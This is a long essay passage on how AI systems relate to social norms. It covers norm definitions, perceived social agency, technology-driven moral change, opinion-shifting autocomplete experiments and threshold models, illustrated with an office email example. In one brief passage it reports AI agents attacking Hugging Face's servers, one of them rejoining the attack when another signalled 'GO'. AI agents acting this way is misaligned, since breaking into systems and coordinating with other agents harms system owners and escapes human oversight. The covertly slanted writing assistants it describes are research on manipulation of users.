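The employee does better by being slow whatever the colleague does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for the colleague, so both are slow and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

A norm changes what the two of them prefer. Someone who follows the norm most prefers that both answer promptly, and next that both answer slowly. Being slow with a prompt colleague falls from first place to third, because it now brings disapproval or a bad conscience, and being prompt with a slow colleague is still the worst result. Each person now does best by matching the other. That leaves two stable outcomes, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does, and which one occurs depends on what people expect of each other.

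The distinction between norms and conventions is not always clear. Bicchieri imagines two people who agree on a signaling code that only one of them likes. If the one who likes it stops using it, the other has made a sacrifice for nothing, so the two may agree on a penalty for failing to use it.

The expectations that matter also come from particular people, called a reference group. These are the people whose behavior and approval someone looks to when deciding what is normal. For the reply rule, an employee's reference group is probably the colleagues she works with, not everyone who emails her.

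### A definition based on behavior

Bicchieri's definition refers to beliefs and preferences, and researchers disagree about whether machines have any. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) offers a definition that mentions neither. The idea comes from research on animals, where a definition based on human psychology may miss norms that animals maintain by other means.

Anagnou and Salge count a pattern as a norm if it is regular in a community, the members maintain it socially, and similar communities could have settled on a different one. Social maintenance requires that the members can affect one another. Each member must also have a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about, that the others can help or harm. A researcher can apply these criteria to people, animals or software.

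The regularity test checks whether members' behavior becomes more alike. If reply times in the office vary as widely as before, there is no regularity to explain.

In the maintenance test, the researcher removes community members' means of rewarding or punishing one another and sees whether the pattern of behavior disappears. Animals in a dry region, for example, would all keep drinking at the only water hole, because the landscape maintains that pattern. A pattern that survives the test can still count as a norm if the same community enforced it in the past, as with a rule that people have internalized.

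In the last test, the researcher runs the system many times from similar starting conditions, or compares similar communities, and checks whether the runs or communities settle on different patterns. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages where laborers farm land for a share of the crop. Almost everyone in a village used the same shares, but shares differed even between villages with similar soil, rainfall and farm sizes.

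The race for speed among trading firms fails this last test. The firm that reacts first to a price change takes the profit, so each firm's speed affects what the others earn. Between Chicago and New York, a new fiber-optic cable cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links later cut it to 8.5. The firms keep this pattern going themselves, since none would pay for speed if it had no rivals. But in every market of this design, firms end up trading as fast as the technology allows. No firm can punish another for being too fast, and a firm that stayed slower would lose money. Anagnou and Salge call a pattern like this "social scaffolding" because the structure of the competition determines the result.

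Pricing algorithms can take part in a social norm. In a 2020 experiment that Anagnou and Salge describe, Calvano and colleagues let programs learn by trial and error to set prices in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and, when one undercut the others, to punish it with a temporary price war. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, the programs arrived at different prices, depending on how they had interacted during each run.

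The contrast also applies to the reply rule. Suppose all forty employees had an assistant like C, the first to answer got the interesting work, and nobody objected to quick replies. Reply times might then fall to a few seconds in every such office. By Anagnou and Salge's tests, this would be a race and not a norm. If colleagues could penalize hasty answers, for example by treating them as careless, different offices could settle on different times.

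Bicchieri rejects purely behavioral definitions of norms because, she says, they don't distinguish a standard of fairness from a habit like brushing one's teeth. The maintenance test largely answers this objection, since people would keep brushing even if nobody could reward or punish them for it. The Ik are a harder case, because a researcher looking for regular exchanges of favors among them would find very few. Anagnou and Salge also count conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, as norms, while Bicchieri separates the two.

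Bicchieri's definition is more useful for the office, because a researcher can ask employees what they expect of each other and what they would do if those expectations changed. The behavioral tests are more useful for groups of machines. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent built on a language model may apologize for breaking a rule and promise to change but then behave as before, so its statements about a norm are poor evidence of whether it follows the norm.

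### Evidence, approval and membership

An AI system could play a part in a social norm as evidence of what is usual, as a source of approval or disapproval, or as a member with something at stake. The first two roles don't require a stake, so a system without one can still affect what people do.

Anything that changes people's beliefs about what others do can serve as evidence. Bicchieri notes that people often infer behavior from its visible results, and that they go wrong if the results have another cause. In the office, a colleague who gets ten replies, each within five minutes, could easily conclude that people here answer at once, when Assistant C wrote all ten. The colleague's empirical expectation has changed, and she may begin to hurry. The effect would be the same if C were a simple timer.

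A machine may be able to influence social norms without communicating. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams imagine self-driving cars that all keep the same distance from the car in front, and suggest that human drivers might start to do the same. They have no data on this. They say the influence would be passive and incidental, and they don't count it as social action by the cars.

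Whether people know that a machine is involved matters more for some rules than for others. A driver has to coordinate with whatever is on the road, so she has a direct reason to adjust to how self-driving cars behave. A colleague who learns that C wrote the ten replies has less reason to hurry, because a reply time chosen by software is only weak evidence of what her coworkers do or expect. It is still some evidence, since they chose to let C answer that quickly.

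Approval and disapproval affect what Jackson and Williams, following earlier research on politeness, call "face". A person's positive face is the self-image that she wants others to approve of, and her negative face is her claim to act freely without others imposing on her. Criticism threatens positive face, and a reminder threatens negative face. Jackson and Williams define a social action as one that threatens or affirms somebody's face. A robot can do this by complimenting someone's choice of snack or asking her to step aside. Engineers can also program a robot to react badly to insults, but anyone who knows how it works can see that it has no face of its own.

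According to Bicchieri, some people care about disapproval because they fear punishment, others because they want to please, and others because they accept the expectation as legitimate. A system can punish if someone gives it the means, such as by letting C report late repliers to a manager. It is harder for a system's expectations to be accepted as legitimate. Bicchieri says it makes no sense to resent a faulty computer, though it is reasonable to resent the seller who knew about the fault. By the same reasoning, a reproach from C should matter to the recipient only if she thinks that a person endorses it, or that C is right about what her colleagues think.

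In practice, people may care less about who offers an excuse. The agreeable replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments had the same effect on readers who believed an AI had written them, so an excuse can work even when it seems to come from something with no stake in the matter.

### Whether a machine has anything at stake

To be a member of a group with social norms, an AI system needs a stake that others can affect. Anagnou and Salge examine an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that resembles Solomon Asch's studies of conformity. Asch found that people would often give an obviously wrong answer if everyone before them had given it. Zhu and colleagues gave language models questions that the models could answer correctly and added a list of earlier participants who had all given the same wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer. They weren't following a norm, because the earlier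 participants were only lines of text and couldn't respond to anything the models did.

The model nevertheless behaved as if agreement mattered to it. Anagnou and Salge call this an "emulated stake", which a model picks up in training from text by and about people who did have reasons to fit in. Bito and colleagues (2026) found signs that the stake is partly social. They put models in a simulated meeting where colleagues argued for one side of a question with no right answer. The models conformed more when the vote was public, when it would count in a performance review, or when they would go on working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models showed this kind of conformity.

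Groups of models can pass all three tests when the experimenter gives them something to gain or lose. In a naming game by Ashery and colleagues, 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked one of ten names, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The group settled on one name, and different runs could settle on different names. Anagnou and Salge call this a norm, but Ashery and colleagues had told the agents to collect points, so the result doesn't show what the models would care about otherwise. A follow-up by Flint and colleagues found that above a certain group size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word, so the convention no longer passes the test of several outcomes.

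C appears to meet the behavioral standard for a stake. It works to keep an inbox free of overdue messages, its colleagues can make that easier or harder, and it changes its timing when they complain. Bicchieri's definition doesn't obviously exclude C either. She treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions that may show only when something challenges them, and C may be disposed to slow down if it learns that nobody else hurries.

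C lacks the problem that the norm exists to solve. The employee has other things to do on Tuesday, and the norm gets her to answer anyway. Replying promptly takes C almost no effort, so it has no temptation to delay. It could follow the rule perfectly and still not need it the way people do. By making promptness look effortless, it could also raise the standard for people who have to give up time to meet it.

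### Reflex or pretense

People often behave towards machines as they would towards other people, even when they know the machines aren't people. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in 1996 that people "automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media", a term that covers computers and robots (quoted in Clark and Fischer, 2023, *Social robots as depictions of social agents*). In one experiment, Nass and two colleagues had a computer teach people some facts in either a male or a female voice. Those who heard the male voice said the computer knew more about technology than about romance, and those who heard the female voice said the opposite.

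Clark and Fischer doubt that such responses are automatic. They describe a robot named Smooth that rolled up to three Danish adults and offered them drinks in English. A woman they call Beth took a glass of water. When the robot said "Cheers!", she lifted the glass and said "Cheers" back, although the robot had no arms to drink with. Then she turned to her companions and spoke in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of an English-speaking guest. One of the men walked around the robot to see what it was carrying, and the other watched it out of the corner of his eye.

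If social responses were automatic, the two men should have behaved more like Beth, and she shouldn't have been able to stop so easily. One short encounter is weak evidence of how people usually behave, but it counts against a claim about all people.

Clark and Fischer propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy. People see a machine, take it to represent a character, and join in the pretense that they are dealing with that character. They can shift their attention between the character and the machine, and they ignore features that aren't part of the pretense, such as a robot's missing arms. They also know that someone else made the robot and is responsible for it. Clark and Fischer include voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa among these depictions.

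Among the many researchers who wrote replies, Orgs and Cross objected that Smooth really offered someone a drink, so it was a social agent and did not pose as one. Eng and colleagues said that people see robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer answered in *On depicting social agents* (2023) that seeing something as a real agent implies that it isn't one. That is a poor argument, because voters who see a politician as honest may be right.

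Clark and Fischer are more convincing about emotions. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, report that they care about it as a pal, and people cry at films. These feelings are real even if their object is not. An audience may be shocked when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but nobody calls for help. Reeves argued in his commentary that some reactions, such as the lurch in the stomach when the camera in an IMAX film passes over a mountain ridge, come before any pretense. Clark and Fischer accept this, which brings their account closer to his.

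The depiction account works best for a visible machine that mostly talks. An AI agent may also issue a refund or cancel a meeting, and these actions happen whether or not anyone is pretending. Similarly, an actor playing a waiter still serves a drink if the drink is real. The account also assumes that people know they are dealing with a machine. A designer who gets an email from C under the employee's name believes, rather than pretends, that a colleague wrote to her, and she applies the reply rule as she would to anyone else.

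### Where the social part comes from

The designer's mistake has several causes. The company that makes C built it to sign with the employee's name, the employee left that setting on, and the office has no rule about disclosing it. In *Anthropomorphism as Social Affordance*, Maeda and Stark (2025) similarly argue that developers, designers, users, cultural settings and institutions together "animate" a chatbot, so that some users see it as a social agent. They discuss companion apps linked to severe harms, including suicide, and conclude that oversight has to reach all of these parties. On this view, users who attribute a chatbot's apparent agency to the machine misperceive it, because that agency comes from the people around the chatbot.

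Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also attributes the social side of the exchange to people, but for a different reason. He argues that when a person and a language model converse, only the person carries the norms. The person decides whether an answer is correct, only people are accountable for what follows from it, and the answer has no standing until somebody takes it up. He says a more capable model would not change this but would make people more likely to forget it.

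Fenoglio would therefore reject Anagnou and Salge's verdict on the naming game. They think it is enough for a norm that agents lose points for a mismatch and adjust. Fenoglio, who mentions the same experiment, says the agents' conventions are stable patterns that become norms only if people at some stage treat them as norms. He thinks a participant in a norm must belong to a practice in which others can challenge it, penalize it and hold it to what it said. He accepts that no test of behavior could establish that an agent has this position, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give it to machines.

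His argument still allows machines considerable influence over norms. Even if the reply rule exists only among people, C can change it by changing what they expect. His third condition also fits B's drafts better than C's actions, because a draft has no effect if nobody reads it, but if C cancels a meeting and nobody reads the notice, half the team may still turn up.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Banks, 2026) defends the opposite view, that relations between people and conversational machines are social. Banks objects to the word "parasocial", which Horton and Wohl introduced in 1956 for the one-sided intimacy that viewers feel with people on a screen. A television host can't respond to a viewer, but a chatbot responds to what its user has just said, and the user responds in turn. Banks calls this reciprocity, which here means only that each side's behavior depends on the other's.

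Some critics say that the relationship between a user and an AI system is too unequal to be reciprocal. Banks replies that parents and children are unequal too. Others say that users only project feelings onto the machine. Banks answers that people do the same with dogs, and that most of us would still call a relationship with a dog social. The comparison with dogs is weaker than it looks, because a dog is worse off when its owner ignores it, and few people would say that about a chatbot.

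Banks is right that a chatbot differs from a television host. The difference affects norms because a system that responds to a person can approve or disapprove of what she in particular did. But reciprocity in Banks's minimal sense isn't enough to take part in a norm. A vending machine gives a drink if the customer pays, and she pays only if it gives drinks, yet neither owes the other an explanation. Bicchieri's normative expectations are about obligation, which Banks deliberately leaves out of the definition of reciprocity.

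### Perceived and actual social agency

People disagree here partly because they describe the same machine from different positions. Jackson and Williams distinguish perceived social agency, which a user can observe, from actual social agency, which a developer who knows how the machine works would find. They take their criteria for agency from Floridi and Sanders and add the capacity for social action.

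Their example is SnackBot, a robot that delivered snacks to people over several months. It moved by itself, but a human operator chose its destinations and selected its remarks from prepared scripts. SnackBot was a social agent to someone who ordered a snack, but the robot alone was not one to its developers, who knew about the operator. To them, the robot and the operator together might have been a social agent.

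Jackson and Williams think that a SnackBot without an operator would still not be an agent from the developer's perspective, because its software follows fixed rules. By that standard, hardly any current machine has actual social agency. They admit that people would also fail the standard if described only as molecules obeying physical laws, but they dismiss that description as useless. "Actual" should therefore be taken to mean what a better-informed observer would say about a machine, not the final truth about it, and observers can be informed about different things.

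Reeves and Nass, Clark and Fischer, and Maeda and Stark focus mainly on how machines appear to their users. Banks and Fenoglio disagree about what the interaction is, regardless of what the user thinks of it. Perceived agency is enough for a machine to give evidence or approval, since both work through people's beliefs, but it can also disappear suddenly. If the head of accounts learns that C wrote the friendly notes she has been getting, she may stop reading them as signs of goodwill, even though C behaves as before.

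Some details of how C works matter to colleagues even if they never think about them. For example, if C keeps no notes, colleagues who try to enforce a rule about its tone by complaining to it can't teach it the rule. Their complaints change nothing unless they reach the employee.

### Whether habits with AI carry over to people

Even if AI systems never belong to the groups that hold norms, people might begin to treat each other the way they have learned to treat machines. An employee who gets drafts from an AI system in seconds, and never thanks it, might become curt with her colleagues or begin to think a next-day reply is slow.

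In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Earp and colleagues (2025) treat whether an AI system can take part in social norms as an open question. They build on research that measured how much care, exchange of benefits, hierarchy and sexual partnership people expect in different relationships. Americans, for example, expect a lot of care between siblings but little hierarchy or keeping track of favors. These expectations predicted how wrong people thought it was to refuse an order or ignore someone's distress in a given relationship.

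Reinecke and colleagues propose collecting the same ratings for AI systems in roles such as assistant, teacher and friend. They also ask whether people will begin to expect humans to act more like AI. Their paper reports no results on either question, but it cites evidence that people may act as if an AI system wants money while saying it doesn't. This suggests that asking people about their expectations won't be enough.

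Chatbot experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim, Kirk and their colleagues measured how a chatbot's manner affects people's feelings or intentions towards others, with mixed results. None of the experiments tested whether a way of behaving, such as giving curt orders, carries over from conversations with a machine to conversations with people.

Bicchieri argues that people pick a norm by quickly comparing the situation they are entering with similar ones they remember and applying the rule that went with those. If she is right, a habit formed with a machine should carry over to people most easily where dealing with the machine resembles dealing with a person. Beth had no trouble treating a talking machine on wheels differently from her friends. An employee who types to B and to her colleagues in the same kind of window has fewer cues to treat them differently. Those who receive C's messages have fewer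 still, because the messages arrive in the same inbox as everyone else's and carry a colleague's name.

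## How tools change social norms

The office's reply rule depends on email, a tool that has no goals and never starts anything. When letters took two days to arrive, nobody could call a colleague rude for not answering by the next evening. Email made a quick answer possible, smartphones made it possible from a train, and a slow answer began to look like neglect. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, use the expectation of prompt replies as one example of how technology changes morality. They also describe a backlash. Some people now add a line to their emails saying they don't expect an answer outside office hours, and some countries have made it illegal for employers to expect one.

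Danaher and Sætra study what people believe to be right or good and how they act on those beliefs, and take no position on whether moral truth changes. They assume that technologies are, at least at first, objects people make to achieve their goals, so their account doesn't depend on the objects being agents. Many of the rules they discuss are social norms in Bicchieri's sense.

### Six mechanisms

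A technology can add options. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body working after the brain had stopped, and so preserve organs that they would previously have lost. This raised the new question of whether doctors may keep a body going to take its organs. Most ethicists decided that they may, preferably with the person's prior consent, and "brain death" became a new way of understanding death. New options also take away excuses. Nobody could blame someone for missing a call on a wired telephone while she was out, but a person with a cell phone may have to explain why she didn't pick up.

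Technology can also change how difficult or risky an action is. Danaher and Sætra draw on research that treats many moral rules as ways of making it harder or riskier to gain at other people's expense. Anonymous comment sections let people insult others with less risk to themselves. Camera phones make rebellion riskier for a girl in a conservative religious community, because anyone present can record her and share the recording.

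The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section shows how this could work for email. An employee who is slow with a prompt colleague gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. Suppose disapproval would lower her payoff by 3. If colleagues notice half of her delays, her expected loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and she does better to answer promptly. If they notice one delay in five, her expected loss is only 0.6, and she does better to be slow. A read receipt makes delays easier to notice because it tells the sender that she has opened the message. It can therefore help sustain the rule without changing anybody's opinion of it.

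Three of the mechanisms concern relationships. One is that technology can bring together people who would never have met, and they then need rules for dealing with each other, such as whether it is acceptable to stop answering someone online without explanation. Another is that technology can change what people in an existing relationship expect. Washing machines and other appliances may have freed women to work outside the home, after which people began to expect them to have jobs. Alternatively, people may have begun to expect cleaner clothes, so women did more washing. Danaher and Sætra don't choose between these accounts, but in both, a machine that only washes clothes changed what household members expected of each other.

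Tools can also change norms by shifting power. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied American car dealers before and after customers could shop online and by phone. In the showroom, customers couldn't easily compare prices or leave, and salespeople often lied to them and invented reasons to hurry. Once customers could check prices elsewhere and hang up, salespeople became more honest without anyone having to persuade them that lying was wrong.

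Technology can change how people see a situation. A monitor that reveals an irregular heartbeat may give whoever reads it a duty to step in. New machines also supply metaphors, and Sætra worries that people who work with robots may come to treat human irrationality as a fault to remove.

Assistant B, which only drafts a reply when an employee presses a button, could affect the office in all six ways.

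| Mechanism | What might change in the office |
|---|---|
| New options | Employees can answer clients in languages they don't speak |
| Different costs | A tactful refusal takes ten seconds instead of ten minutes |
| New relationships | Clients abroad start writing directly to junior staff |
| Different expectations | People miss a thank-you note more when it takes no effort to write |
| Different balance of power | A new employee can dispute a contract in a lawyer's style |
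| Different perception | A short, plain message begins to look careless |

### How contraception weakened two taboos

Sex outside marriage used to carry a high risk of pregnancy, which was one reason for the taboo against it. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that effective contraception cut the risk from more than 85 percent a year to less than 5 percent. If the risk stays the same from year to year, cutting it from 85 to 5 percent raises a couple's chance of going two years without a pregnancy from about 2 percent to about 90 percent.

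This let the couple have the pleasure and intimacy with far less danger. It presumably also gave parents and neighbors less to fear from a couple's behavior, and so less reason to punish it. Bicchieri's account suggests how this lower private risk could then change the norm. As more couples ignored the rule, others learned that many people no longer followed it, and later that few would condemn them for breaking it. Conditional followers then had no reason to keep following it. Danaher and Sætra report that sex outside marriage is now widely accepted, and that most people ignore the rule against it even in countries where the dominant religion still condemns it.

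The economist Marina Adshade has analyzed a second effect. Some of the people who took advantage of the new norm used no contraception, or used it and had it fail, so more unmarried people had children. As this became common, it lost much of its stigma too. Contraceptives thus helped make births outside marriage respectable. The contraceptives weren't pursuing that outcome, and it would be odd to say that their makers were.

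Contraception's effect on norms is hard to separate from the effects of religion, women's employment and the law, which changed during the same decades. Danaher and Sætra explicitly leave the legalization of abortion out of their account of Adshade's argument, and they don't claim that technology was decisive. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a published reply to them, adds that a technology's moral effects depend on the concepts people apply to it, such as "reproductive autonomy". A couple has a complaint against someone who withholds the pill only if they regard using it as the exercise of a right, rather than just a way to avoid trouble.

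Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors compare the pill with the early pregnancy test and brain death, and argue that existing accounts leave out moral uncertainty. When a technology makes a new situation possible, people may not know which of their old rules applies and have to find out. Contraception is therefore best seen as one important cause among several, because it put the old rule under pressure but people still had to work out what should replace it.

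### Speed bumps and ultrasound

The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued that engineers who install a speed bump delegate the work of a police officer or a conscience to a lump of concrete. A driver may slow down near a school because she cares about the children or because she wants to protect her car's suspension, but the result for the children is the same. Latour concluded that sociologists who look only at people will miss much of what holds a society together.

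The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed this idea into a theory of mediation, which holds that technologies shape how people perceive the world and act in it. In a passage that Danaher and Sætra quote, he says they have "an active, though not a final, role in morality". His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan shows the fetus as a separate being and measures signs of its health, such as a fold at the back of the neck, so it presents the fetus as a possible patient. Where abortion is available, the scan also makes having the child a choice, even after conception. The effect depends on what the parents already believed. If they think of the fetus as a child with a claim to protection, the picture may confirm that view.

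Verbeek says that a technology and its user together have a "composite" moral agency, so by "active" he does not mean that the scanner is an agent by itself. His position is closer to the view that agency lies in the relation between people and machines. The scanner has no goals of its own, and neither does a speed bump, which would stay in place even if every child moved away.

Experiments can test mediation more directly than history can. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment that Shirado and colleagues published in 2023, in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a coordination task repeated over several rounds. The researchers varied whether the vehicles had automatic braking or steering and whether the drivers could communicate, and they recorded who gave way. Automatic braking made drivers more willing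 to give way. With automatic steering, which swerved for them, the pairs failed to develop the habit of taking turns, and this effect persisted after the researchers switched the assistance off. The steering system had no view about courtesy, but it kept courtesy from developing by removing the situations in which two drivers need something from each other.

### Writing assistants that change opinions

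AI that only suggests text can influence people in a similar way. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with GPT-3, a model now several generations old. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to favor one side.

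Participants with an assistant that favored social media were about twice as likely as those without one to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also affected participants' opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so laziness doesn't explain the effect. Most didn't notice the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

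The newest replication comes from Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, who published two experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The first, on standardized tests in schools, had 1,485 participants, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). Suggestions that favored testing moved opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Participants who instead read a list of the same arguments before writing changed their minds less.

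In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, which the 2023 study had not done. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side among people who used it, but not among those who wrote alone. Telling participants about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

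This is good evidence for a short-term effect with newer models and more divisive subjects. It isn't fully independent, because four of the six researchers had worked on the 2023 study. The assistants were also far more one-sided than a company would normally intend.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by reanalyzing 1,291 of the sessions from 2023 and interviewing 19 new participants while replaying what each had just written. People usually start writing by searching their memory for something to say. Here a suggestion appeared within a second or two of a pause, so participants began to consider whether they agreed with it. If they did, or at least didn't object, they often kept it and added examples from their own lives. One participant said they wouldn't have thought of "misinformation" and "hate speech" without the assistant. Others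 rejected a suggestion but then argued against it, so they still wrote about the subject it had raised.

The logs support this account. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favorable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. Participants still felt in control because they could always delete text they had accepted, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant would offer.

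Simply displaying an answer can also influence people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33 percent of cases where the system disagreed with them and 0.3 percent of cases where it agreed.

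Like the persuasion experiments, these studies measured private opinions and judgments, usually minutes later, rather than norms. For such effects to change a norm, many people would have to use assistants with the same slant and then read each other's posts. That is plausible, because most people use the same few products. With contraception, by contrast, the norm clearly changed, but the cause is harder to isolate than in these studies.

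### Suggested replies and borrowed words

Messaging programs often suggest short replies, such as "Sounds good!", that a person can send with one tap. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) reports two randomized experiments on the use of these replies in text conversations. People who used suggested replies communicated faster and in more positive language, and conversation partners saw each other as closer and more cooperative. But people judged a partner more harshly when they suspected that partner of using suggested replies.

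So the same message can seem friendly or careless depending on how the reader thinks it was written. If everybody in the office uses B, people may give less weight to warmth and look for another sign of effort, such as a phone call or a spelling mistake.

Suggestions can also change what sounds normal. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarizes earlier experiments in which a positively slanted model led people to write more favorable reviews. In another experiment, Indian writers who worked with an AI system described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms, closer to how a Western outsider might.

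The effect may even reach speech. Yakura and colleagues, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), studied about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT had edited, so the researchers later added podcasts, where people talk more freely, and found a rise there too. These findings are correlations, and they concern a convention rather than a norm in Bicchieri's sense, since hardly anyone would punish a speaker for saying "examine" instead of "delve". Word choice probably changes more easily than a rule that somebody has an interest in defending.

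### Large models as cultural technologies

The drift towards common words and topics is what one would expect from a system that summarizes what people have already written. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares these models with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, and argues that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as printing did.

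Large models resemble markets in that both compress information. A price sums up a vast number of facts about who can make a product and who wants it, and buyers can act on it without knowing any of them. An election result does something similar for opinions, and in both cases most of the detail is lost. A large model compresses text in this way, and users can ask it to rearrange the result. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and colleagues argue that people mistake the model for an agent because they are used to getting information through characters in stories. They call chatbots the successors of Peter Rabbit, and say that real agents can act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and devise new goals.

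This view explains well how B could influence the office. If the designer asks B to draft an apology for a late reply, B writes something close to the usual apology in the text it learned from. Her reference group for apologies used to be about forty colleagues. Now she also gets evidence of what is usual from a great many strangers, though she may not think of it that way. Farrell and colleagues note that such models work best in common situations and worst in rare ones, which could make a culture more uniform. They also think people could design systems to bring out the variety in the text the models learn from, and they leave open which effect will be stronger.

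Compression also affects who has power. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The grades had no aims of their own, but the people who used them did, and the owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good grain with worse until the whole lot just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to say how, because the grades looked like a technical matter.

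The essay also discusses the American armed services, whose branches use different terms for similar things. A language model could translate between them, but some of the terms differ because the branches work differently, and a smooth translation would hide that. A drafting tool might hide disapproval in the same way. If the head of accounts is annoyed about a late answer and B turns her complaint into a cheerful reminder, the designer may never learn that answering late broke a rule. Norms depend on sanctions that people can recognize, so a tool that makes everyone sound polite could weaken the reply rule.

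The theory that large models are like library catalogs does not easily explain AI agents, which by late 2026 had solved major open problems in mathematics and broken into computer systems. Shalizi and Farrell (2026) extend this theory in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They draw on Albert Lord's research on Yugoslav singers, who could perform epics for hours without having memorized them. The singers recombined stock characters, phrases and scenes, so every performance was different. They argue that a language model does this with nearly everything people have written. Inside an agent's loop, the story the model generates can also affect the world and change in response to what happens.

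They think this also explains some failures. Because a model has learned from all kinds of stories, it can slip from the role it is playing into another. They discuss an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face's servers. One agent had apparently stopped taking part but rejoined when another sent it the message "GO" with a six-minute deadline, as a character in a thriller might.

The original 2025 argument distinguished agents from large models partly by agents' ability to act on a changing world. In the extension, Shalizi and Farrell accept that systems built on those models act, and base their argument instead on where the systems' knowledge and roles come from. But as the dispute over built-in rules showed, those origins don't determine whether a system is an agent. The cultural-technology view is therefore more convincing about the content of a system's influence than about whether the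 system acts. It suggests, for example, that if nobody tells Assistant C how soon to reply, C will apply a standard from other people's offices.

### What these mechanisms leave unexplained

Contraceptives, ultrasound scanners and autocomplete affect what people expect of each other without having beliefs or intentions. So if C changed the reply rule, that alone would not show that C differs from email. Anyone who thinks that AI agents matter for norms in a special way has to show that they influence norms differently from tools.

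The mechanisms explain why an old rule comes under pressure better than they explain which rule replaces it. Email made it easy to answer quickly everywhere, yet one office may expect a reply within the hour and another by the next day, and some governments have stepped in while others haven't. The outcome depends on how people respond to each other, including whom they copy and whom they criticize, which Danaher and Sætra's list barely covers.

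It also barely addresses pressure that varies by person and changes with each person's response. Effective contraception lowered the risk for everyone who used it, whether or not their neighbors approved. A speed bump is the same height for every driver and doesn't change with how they react.

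## Experiments with AI agents in human groups

A new habit spreads through an office when people copy one another, but people differ in how many others they need to see do it first. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models this difference mathematically. A person's threshold is the number or share of other people who have to act before that person will. For example, an employee who starts answering messages within the hour once ten colleagues do so has a threshold of ten. A threshold quantifies how Bicchieri's conditional followers respond to what others do, but not to what others approve of.

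### How one participant can tip a crowd

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if nobody else does. The other 99 have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 99. The first broken window brings in the person with threshold 1. Two people are now rioting, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

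If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator breaks a window and nobody joins in. A newspaper would probably describe the original crowd as radicals and the altered one as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though the two crowds differ by only one person's threshold. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what their group does.

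Suppose an artificial participant that always acts joins the altered crowd. There are now two rioters, the instigator and the artificial participant, so both people with threshold 2 join. That makes four, so the people with thresholds 3 and 4 join, and soon all 100 people are rioting. The artificial participant doesn't need intentions or language to have this effect.

A machine can influence the others only if they count it as one of the group. In Granovetter's model, some people can carry more weight than others. Someone with a threshold of 50 percent who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 stays out. But if she has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and counts each friend double, the rioters become 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and she joins. A machine can likewise count for less than a person. If people in the altered crowd treat it as half a person, they count one and a half rioters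 instead of two, and nobody else joins. Assistant C would count in full, because it signs its emails with a colleague's name.

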